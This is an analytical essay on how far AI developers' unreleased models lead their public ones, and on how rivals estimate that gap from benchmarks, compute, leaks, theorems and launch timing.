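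A developer that trails the leaders has less reason to hold a model back, because it needs attention. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just below the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and well above the 58.2% of GPT-6 Astra. If Moonshot had kept the model secret, it would have lost sales and publicity without protecting much of a lead.

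The leader has a strong reason to release, since it can charge the most for its product. But it doesn't need to sell its best model to have the best one on the market. If a follower releases everything it has and scores 160, a leader with an internal model at 170 can release one at 162 and still come first. The public would then see a lead of 2 points when the real lead is 10.

Leaders probably have more reason to withhold capabilities than followers do, and comparisons of released models probably understate large leads. In a close race the leader has much less freedom to do this, because a model it holds back for three months may be second-best by the time it goes on sale. The evidence for this is a handful of cases, several of them from Anthropic, and there are exceptions. A follower about to overtake the leader may want to hide its progress so that the leader does not speed up, and one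 that has fallen badly behind may want to hide that from its investors.

### What a rival can infer from silence

Suppose company A has released nothing for six months. It may have a strong model that it considers too dangerous to sell, it may have failed to build one, or it may be hiding a strong model and using it to extend its lead. Company B sees no release in any of these cases, but would want to respond differently to each. B has room to slow down if A has failed, but is falling further behind every month if A is hiding a lead.

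Caution is harder to interpret, because its effect depends on what A is cautious about. A company that fears hackers can still let its own staff use the model, as Anthropic did before it announced Mythos Preview. A company that doubts its control over the model may restrict staff use or stop training, which slows its progress. Two companies with the same gap between internal and public capabilities today could therefore have very different gaps in six months.

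A can explain itself, but it could give the same explanation even if it were false, and "too dangerous to release" sounds much better than "too expensive to run" or "not very good". Test results that outsiders have confirmed are more convincing, but this openness can also make B think a concealed lead is more likely. Suppose B considers caution, failure and a concealed lead equally likely, and A then publishes strong results that outside testers confirm. B can rule out failure, so the chances of caution and a concealed lead each rise from a third to a half.

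That calculation assumes that a company concealing a lead is as likely to publish its results as a cautious one. If it is only a quarter as likely, the chance that a company that publishes is concealing a lead falls to one in five. Publishing therefore reassures a rival only to the extent that a company concealing a lead would be less likely to do it.

Even when a developer honestly explains why it is withholding a model, the decision can serve other purposes too. Withholding Mythos Preview from general sale kept it away from most hackers. It also made the model harder for competitors to copy and left more chips for other work, while Anthropic's own staff went on using it. A rival that believed Anthropic was sincere about the danger would still have had reason to worry about these advantages.

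## How large the gap has been

The clearest way to measure the gap between a developer's best internal model and its best released model is to give both the same tests, with the same tools and computing power. Outsiders rarely have the access needed to do this. METR has come closest, once by testing four companies' internal models and once by studying Anthropic's records.

### Four companies' best models in early 2026

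METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about the models' capabilities, the company's use of AI and the pace of progress. METR assessed the companies rather than particular products, so it included models even if their developers had no plans to release them.

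METR mainly wanted to know whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could start running inside these companies without permission, so it had to find out how capable they were. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In one of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent.

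These findings describe how capable the agents were but don't measure how far the private models exceeded the public ones. METR drew on tests of both kinds of model for its conclusions, but its summaries give no score for the difference. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which left rivals with little help in working out who was ahead.

The terms would have let a company hide a large gap. Any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers know that four companies finished but not whether others started. Participants could also redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could therefore have removed a comparison between its internal and public models without METR flagging it, as long as the comparison did not affect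 those conclusions. There is no sign that any company did this. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR counted as an improvement on earlier arrangements.

### Two measured gaps at Anthropic

A large gap opened at Anthropic during METR's assessment. Staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, when the company was selling Claude Opus 4.6. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts Mythos Preview about 8 points above Opus 4.6 on the capability index, and counts that difference as more than eight months of progress made in two months. The February version may have been weaker than the one scored, so the gap may have been smaller at first.

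Most customers had nothing comparable until June. When Anthropic released another model, Opus 4.8, on 28 May, it was still promising models with Mythos-level hacking ability "in the coming weeks", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Anthropic credited the jump in capability to human research rather than help from AI but would not publish the details, so rivals could see how big the jump was without knowing whether Anthropic could repeat it.

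By the summer, the known gap was much smaller. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used it heavily for coding and other work and described it as one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. Model 2 scored 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own version of the index. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, that would be only about a month of progress. Anthropic sells Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5, so except on the topics Fable 5 blocks, Model 2 was about a month ahead of what the public could buy.

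METR dates the models in that August disclosure to 15 July, five weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. Ordinary progress in that time would roughly account for a lead of about a month. Anthropic therefore probably had little unreleased capability when it launched Fable 5, unless the disclosure left out a stronger model then in training.

Mowshowitz suspects that 1.5 points is too low. Anthropic noted that Model 2 was a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and Mowshowitz takes the comparison itself as a hint that Model 2 was several releases ahead. This is weak evidence, since the comparison would also hold if Model 2 were only a small improvement. A better reason for doubt is that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, a problem that METR raised and that Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) repeats. If a released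 model already gets nearly every question right, a much better internal model can score only slightly higher.

Saturation affects public models too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a METR study, published in November, of how useful public models are for AI research. Its full title adds that their capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The gap is the difference between two measurements, so errors in either can distort it.

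### METR's study of Anthropic's records

METR returned to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. This time, as Brinsa explains, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

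To put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, METR dated each from the day it became available to most employees. In its main analysis, scores on Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

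Mowshowitz attributes the modest increase in that figure, from an earlier estimate of about 1.7, to the addition of recent internal models. Those models were mainly useful because they made a one-time jump at Mythos a less likely explanation.

The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR suggested that the number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

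METR's overall judgement that progress had roughly doubled also rests on evidence that readers cannot see. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The forecasts would have been especially useful to a rival because they concern models Anthropic had not finished. METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

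If McCandlish is right, full publication would have narrowed the gap by helping competitors catch up. But Anthropic could have used the same argument to hide details that were merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell whether it did. Halfway through the study, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not reached a conclusion on this by then, so nothing suggests the company was hiding a bad result.

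METR had also seen the private version of Anthropic's August report, and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The public version's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was true of that indicator, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic was accelerating.

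Outsiders' estimates could have been far off. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The public wording doesn't rule out such an estimate, because that range is also below 2.

Insiders' impressions can also overstate the gap. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress was only about twice as fast. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run. This is a reason for caution when staff describe an unreleased model as far more powerful than anything on sale. They may be right about their own work, but a model can be far more useful for some tasks and only slightly better at others.

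### OpenAI's figures on its research agents

In September 2026, OpenAI published evidence about how AI is helping its research. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In November, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents had completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a trained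 model).

The company's measurements have some weaknesses. The Rundown AI notes that the September success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, the chart would show a success rate of 50%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Among successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half needed a human to step in.

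These figures show that agents are becoming more useful inside OpenAI, but they are weak evidence about the gap because they do not compare an unreleased model with a released one on the same tasks. The rise from 23% to 46% could come from better models, better tools or more computing power. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the highest spending at $23,000. Few customers could afford that, so OpenAI would keep some of its advantage even if it released its best model.

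### Theorems from unreleased models

Some of the most striking evidence of unreleased capabilities comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error. In November, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with a research version of Claude.

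GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers, dated 4 December, in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers construct spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, which the conjecture rules out.

A correct proof gives a lower bound on what a developer's model can do with the computing power and human help it had. The developer may have tried harder problems without success, or may have better unpublished results. It may also have trained a stronger model while writing up the proof.

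The proof sets a lower bound on internal capability, but not on the gap. Measuring the gap would also require knowing that the best released model could not have found the proof with the same resources. That no outsider had already found it with a released model is only weak evidence of a gap, because few outsiders could spend as much on trying.

The size of the gap is hard to infer from results because more computing power can make up for a weaker model. Suppose a released model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof on each attempt and an internal model has a 1 in 100 chance. If the attempts are independent and software can check each proof, failed attempts cost only money. The internal model then has about a 63% chance of finding the proof within 100 attempts, and the released model has about the same chance within 1,000. A rival that sees only the finished proof cannot tell whether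 the developer used the better model or paid for ten times as many attempts with the released one.

This is a serious problem if developers use thousands of times more computing power than their customers, as Wildeford guessed. A rival might conclude that it needs a better model when it needs a bigger computing budget. But if a released model has no realistic chance of finding the central idea needed to solve a problem, even 10,000 times as many attempts may not be enough.

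The mathematics results are also a selection of successes from a much larger number of attempts. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the October model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It solved or made progress on about 9% of them, which is extraordinary if most of the problems had defeated human experts.

A model that excels at proofs may not be as far ahead at other work. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use when software can check an answer, as it can with a formal proof. METR likewise found that agents were strongest when progress was easy to check. OpenAI's agents still fail at most inference coding, so a rival could be badly wrong to infer a huge general lead from the proof of a famous theorem.

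The theorems are strong evidence that, by late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models that could do research mathematics at a very high level. Rivals could not tell from the theorems how much better those models were at building the next generation of AI, which matters more for the race.

### Whether the gap grew during 2026

People who follow the industry guess that internal models are about six months ahead of public ones. This could mean the delay before release or the amount of progress the public has not seen, and in 2026 the two were quite different. Mythos Preview was more than eight months ahead of Opus 4.6 at the old pace of progress, but the public had a model at least as capable after 105 days. Model 2 was only about a month ahead of Fable 5. Six months therefore understates the progress Anthropic held back in the spring and greatly overstates what it held back in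 July.

At Anthropic, the measured gap shrank from about 8 points in the spring to 1.5 in July. The numbers may not be exactly comparable, since Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, but this seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. The release of Fable 5 in June is a much better explanation.

The gap probably widened again in the autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI both obtained major mathematical results from unreleased models, and progress at Anthropic had become so fast that each month of delay in releasing a model added about twice as much to the gap as before. But both companies also released better models during those months, and no public scores exist for the best internal models they had in December. There is too little evidence to tell whether the gap at the end of the year was larger than Anthropic's in the spring.

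Patel expects the gap to grow. Releasing a model takes a lot of tedious work, such as building safeguards and training the model to make slides, which does little to speed up AI research. A company that expects to reach superintelligence soon may decide that the extra sales are not worth the distraction. Public anger over lost jobs could also make companies more reluctant to release models. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic had some of the same reasons to hold back in the spring and still released a model at the level of Mythos Preview in June.

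METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026. If it published the shared models' scores alongside those of the best released models, outsiders could compare the gap across companies and begin to track whether it was growing.

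## How outsiders estimate what a rival has not released

Developers don't regularly publish scores for their internal models, so rivals have to rely on indirect evidence. Some incidents set a lower bound. If a company's model breaks into a real network, rivals know the company has a model at least that good at hacking. The computing power a developer can get sets a rough upper bound, because the developer can't train a model that needs more.

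### Chips and electricity

Frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which someone has to buy, house, power and cool. Only a few factories make these chips, so outsiders can follow them more easily than they can follow models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million.

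In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power capacity of a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units, whose type, size and number indicate how much heat the buildings can shed and therefore how much electricity the computers inside can use. They left out one zone because it had few cooling towers, and modern AI servers use far more power in the same space than ordinary ones. Their estimate for the other four buildings was 286 megawatts. Moving fans and a plume of vapour suggested that the site was running, although one building had yet to start.

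To convert electricity into computing power, they used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. The working chips came to the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and the top of the range would be only an eighth of it.

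This limits what anyone could have trained at Horinger alone, but it is weak evidence of what anyone has trained there. The campus probably serves many customers, and a developer with better methods can train a better model on the same chips.

An upper bound based only on the chips inside a country can also be too low. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at a million H100-equivalents in 2026, about twelve times the Horinger estimate. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation*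 (2026) lists chip smuggling as another way around American export controls.

Outsiders may also miss whole data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The equipment for a site a hundredth of that size fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like any other air conditioning. They cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to hide.

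Electricity records would help find a covert training site only if it used the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors with roughly that output, so a state might be able to generate the power covertly. A developer could also spread training over many small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies as a growing problem for detection.

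Owners often announce their data centres, but their announcements can be wrong. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company statements with images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. Independent estimates sometimes rely on the owner's statements too. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an Epoch AI note that estimated 110,000 chips were in operation at one site, based partly on turbines that looked connected and partly on Elon Musk's tweets.

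### Staff, leaks and spies

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists researchers, data-centre operators, hardware vendors and air-conditioning technicians among them. It argues that a state project would have the same problem, however carefully the state divided up the work and chose discreet staff.

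Hiring shows what a company intends to do, often before it has a model to hide. Group resignations are harder to interpret, because people leave failing projects as well as successful ones that frighten them. There seems to be no well-documented case of outsiders identifying an unreleased model from staff movements alone. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, and only two included monitoring where researchers work.

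Leaks are more specific about what a company already has, as Mills's article was about Anthropic and OpenAI. But leakers rarely provide test scores.

A spy who stole a model could test it directly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments get access to models, possibly through espionage, to evaluate them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* considers the theft of unreleased models a greater danger to the US than anything involving public ones. Theft would remove much of the thief's uncertainty. It would also close much of the gap in capabilities, since the thief could then use the model. Outsiders cannot know how often this happens, because successful thieves have good reason to keep it secret.

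### Anonymous tests, official documents and accidents

Developers sometimes put an unreleased model on a public comparison site under a made-up name, so that users rate it without knowing who built it. In May 2024, users of the site Chatbot Arena could try a strong model called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", which OpenAI staff soon confirmed was a version of GPT-4o. A rival could have tested OpenAI's next product there a few days early. These tests mostly reveal models that are nearly ready for release, because a developer would not put a model it wanted to hide on a public website.

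System cards can describe models that outsiders cannot use. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview gave outsiders enough information to debate its capabilities, and *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiled all the public evidence on the model's hacking abilities. Organisations with access knew more but did not necessarily share it. JPMorganChase, which tested Mythos, says its report on the US and China leaves out anything it learned from those tests.

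Companies that sell shares to the public must also tell investors about their business. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended S-1, the American filing for a stock-market listing, that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall pace and the models it expected to build, rather than to what it had observed from current models. Rivals have some reason to trust such a statement, because investors can sue over false ones. But lawyers also tend to warn investors about everything that might happen, and the filing contained no score that a rival could compare with its own.

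Some laws require developers to report on their internal use of AI models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so officials can read them without competitors gaining access.

Security incidents are some of the most convincing evidence, since companies do not normally cause them on purpose to show off a model. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the OpenAI model behind the July break-in at Hugging Face found new security holes without human help. That sets a high minimum for estimates of its hacking ability. But Booz Allen also argues that danger increasingly depends on the whole system, including the tools around the model, so a rival cannot attribute all of the success to the model. Rivals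 would also lack this kind of evidence about an equally good model whose developer was careful enough to avoid an incident.

Launch dates are another signal, though developers can choose them with rivals in mind.

### A striking result and a quiet quarter

A simple calculation shows how much a rival should learn from a striking public result, such as the proof of a famous conjecture. Suppose company B thinks there is a 20% chance that company A holds an unreleased next-generation model. If A has one, there is a 50% chance that A will produce such a result this quarter. If A doesn't, the chance is 5%, because A might still get lucky or spend heavily on computing power. If the result appears, B should raise its estimate from 20% to about 71%.

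Of 100 companies in A's position, 20 would have the model, and 10 of those would produce a striking result in a given quarter. Of the 80 without the model, 4 would produce one anyway. Since 10 of the 14 companies with a striking result have the model, B should raise its estimate from 20% to about 71% if A produces one. Of the 86 companies without a striking result, 10 have the model, so B should lower its estimate only to about 12% after a quarter without one.

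The two changes are so unequal because a striking result is ten times as likely from a company with the model as from one without it. Silence is only about twice as likely from a company without the model (95%) as from one with it (50%). Silence would be more reassuring if companies with the model nearly always revealed it:

| Chance that a company with the model produces a result | B's estimate after a result | B's estimate after silence |
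|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 71% | 12% |
| 90% | 82% | 3% |

When a rival is secretive, like the company in the top row, its silence lowers B's estimate by only one percentage point, so B learns almost nothing from it.

A longer silence may not help B much either, because a company that hid its model in spring will probably hide it in summer too. If A instead had an independent 50% chance of producing a result each quarter, B's estimate would fall to about 6% after two quiet quarters and 4% after three. In the opposite extreme, half of the companies with the model reveal it immediately and the other half never do. B's estimate then stays at about 12% however many quiet quarters follow. It even rises slightly, because companies without the model occasionally produce a lucky result and drop out of the silent group.

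A rival that stops publishing on a subject may also be working on it in secret. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov drew this conclusion in 1942 after noticing that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

All of these numbers depend on B's guesses. If A can spend enough on computing power to have a 25% chance of a striking result without a new model, a result raises B's estimate only to 33%. The starting estimate matters too, since a nervous competitor that began at 50% would still be at 34% after a quarter without a striking result, which is above the calmer competitor's starting estimate.

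### Ranking developers by their released models

Most public comparisons of AI developers avoid these guesses by looking only at released models. The best known are Epoch AI's comparisons of open-weight and closed models, which put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in 2025, or about 7 points on Epoch AI's capability index, and at four months in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a similar lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on how long a task each model can complete.

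Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months for two other recent open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two recent ranges overlap.

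*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because the count keeps rising until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

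All of these lags measure released models only. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag between two developers' internal capabilities is:

internal lag = public lag + leader's deployment lag − follower's deployment lag

Suppose Anthropic had its matching model, Claude Fable 5.1, for six weeks before release, and Moonshot had K3.1 Pro for two weeks. The internal lag would then be 64 + 42 − 14, or 92 days. If Moonshot had instead held its model for ten weeks, the internal lag would be 36 days.

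When two developers are close, unequal deployment lags can reverse their order. Suppose A and B both launch models today, and each has been improving by 2 points a month:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of released model | 164 | 160 |
| Deployment lag | 1 month | 4 months |
| Progress since the released model | 2 points | 8 points |
| Score of internal model | 166 | 168 |

B is actually 2 points ahead, although A leads by 4 points in public. B's extra three months of lag hide 6 points, which is more than A's public lead. An extra lag of less than two months would not have reversed the order. If both developers were improving twice as fast, any extra lag over one month would reverse it.

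Leads at the frontier are often small. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, just behind another Claude model and a GPT model, which shared first place. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic almost certainly had some version of Fable 5.2 in October, so that month's ranking probably made Google look closer to Anthropic than it was, unless Google also had an unreleased model that was just as good.

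The scores are uncertain even for models that anyone can test. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2, with a range from 155.4 to 165.8, and Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 156.2, with a range from 153.1 to 164.1. These ranges overlap so much that it is unclear which model should rank higher. Epoch AI also lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which it marks as unreleased and does not score.

### Errors in both directions

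Companies choose which successes to publicise, which tends to make outsiders' estimates too high. Anyone who hears only about OpenAI's successes in mathematics, for example, will overestimate its model's reliability. Rumours can also inflate estimates, especially when several reports come from a single source. In the earlier example, two independent striking results would raise B's estimate from 20% to 96%. If the second is a retelling of the first, the estimate should stay at the 71% B reached after the first.

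Outsiders underestimate a rival's abilities when it works in secret, releases only modest models, or removes abilities before release. If other open-weight developers remove hacking skills as Moonshot did, the six-to-seven-month lag in hacking exaggerates how far behind they are internally. But closed developers also restrict hacking in their public models, which makes the lag look smaller.

These errors do not cancel out when an observer compares two companies. A company that boasts will seem stronger than an equally capable one that keeps quiet, so rivals may watch the wrong competitor.

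An estimate can also seem mistaken when it was roughly right. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI told senior American officials it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek then became the first developer outside the US to replicate OpenAI's breakthrough in reasoning models, and the newspaper treats this as a challenge to the estimate. But by Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days, or a little over four months, after the first closed model that matched it. DeepSeek may have shocked officials because they had not realized how short a four-month lead is.

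### What states can see and companies cannot

Intelligence agencies can use methods that would be illegal for a company, such as recruiting spies, intercepting messages and breaking into networks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as highly feasible and available within a year. Agencies could also gain physical access to data centres. Lawfare discusses security standards that would make it harder to enter one and tamper with its equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research can, but there is too little public information to show how much smaller.

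Researchers at AI companies can tell whether a rival's result needed a new idea or just a lot of money, because they have tried similar things themselves. An intelligence agency that intercepted a rival's training results might need this expertise to know whether they were impressive. Companies also learn about each other by hiring from the same pool of people, sharing suppliers and customers, and testing each other's products every day. These contacts are of little use for assessing a foreign military programme whose staff do not change jobs or go to conferences.

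A government could combine the two kinds of knowledge, but an agency may not want to show its evidence to a company's researchers, and the company may not want to explain its best methods to officials.

Published assessments of China's position mostly describe models that anyone can test. The intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) used public ratings to estimate that China lagged by three to six months. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood (2026) cited Epoch AI's estimate of an average lag of seven months since 2023, and Chan put the lag at several months or more. Chan added that Chinese policymakers want AI for industry and public services rather than AGI. If that is true, a large secret AGI programme is less likely. These estimates of the lag draw on much the same public tests, so treating them as independent would make a reader too confident.

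American intelligence agencies made AI a major theme of their annual threat report in March 2026, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Any detailed estimate they have of China's unreleased models would probably be classified. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, the security researcher Carlos Perez says that China operates models that are not public, so the real gap between American and Chinese models could be smaller or larger than comparisons suggest. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, prefers to ask what Chinese systems can do rather than how far behind they are. That question makes sense for someone defending a power grid, but a competitor deciding whether it can safely slow down still needs to know how large the gap is.

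Outsiders have much better evidence of hidden capability in the US. Acharya and Delaney consider unreleased models America's greatest technological advantage, and theorems, leaks and METR's studies support the claim that such models exist. The evidence may be better partly because of how much American companies and their employees talk.

The evidence for a secret Chinese programme is much weaker. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that a huge military complex near the capital could hide one, since training works best when all the chips are in one place. It reports no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there and adds that China would conceal any that existed. Concealment is possible, but a single enormous data centre is the kind that satellites find most easily. The lack of visible cooling equipment is therefore fairly good evidence against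 a large working site there, though weak evidence against a small one.

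## What the timing of launches reveals

When an AI company launches a model within hours of a rival's surprise announcement, the timing shows that the model was ready to launch that day. Commentators often go further and conclude that the company was holding the model, meaning that it could have launched earlier but chose to wait for the right moment. If that were generally true, rivals could use launch dates to detect hidden models. But a model can be ready without having been held, so an outsider also needs evidence that the launch date moved or that the finished model sat idle.

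A quick response puts a lower bound on how far along the work was. Suppose a company needs at least three weeks to launch a finished model, because it has to arrange outside tests, write documentation and set aside chips. If it launches one day after an announcement it did not expect, it must have done at least 20 days of that work beforehand. It would also have done that work if it had always planned to launch that day.

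These are the best-documented cases:

| First event | Second event | Time between | Could outsiders use the second one that day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 1.5, 15 February 2024 | OpenAI's Sora, 15 February 2024 | A few hours | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Google I/O conference, 14 May 2024 | 24 hours | Some of Google's announcements |
| DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | 11 days | Yes |
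| Google's Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 23 days | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | Under half an hour | Yes |
| OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October 2026 | Anthropic's refutation, 26 October 2026 | Less than a day | Yes, as a paper |
| Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, 23 November 2026 | OpenAI's proof, 23 November 2026 | 3 hours 47 minutes | Yes, as a paper |

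### Dates that rivals know in advance

OpenAI presented GPT-4o at 10 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, exactly a day before the opening speech at Google I/O, Google's yearly conference for software developers. Google had published the conference date months earlier, so OpenAI could plan around it. OpenAI may have delayed the launch or hurried to hit the date, and the timing alone doesn't show which. The model was also only partly ready. Users began to get its text and image features that day, but the new voice mode that dominated the presentation didn't reach a first small group of customers until 30 July.

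Companies can also time launches around a rival's financial events. Wright (2026) points out in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI's Latest Model Release* that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 two days before Anthropic was expected to go public. OpenAI had good reason to want attention that week, but because Anthropic's plans were public, OpenAI could have scheduled its work to finish by then. The launch is therefore poor evidence that GPT-6.2 had been finished for long.

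Launch plans can also leak. Journalists often get briefings before an announcement, and cloud companies that sell several developers' models have to prepare for each release. The launches of 5 February 2026 look like an example. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) puts them "within minutes of each other". FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI GPT-5.3 Codex Launch Within Minutes* gives a gap of 20 to 27 minutes and reports that Anthropic had moved its announcement forward by 15 minutes, to 9:45 a.m. Pacific time. FoxxeLabs is not a strong source, but if the detail is right, the most likely reason for such a small change is that Anthropic expected OpenAI to launch at 10 a.m.

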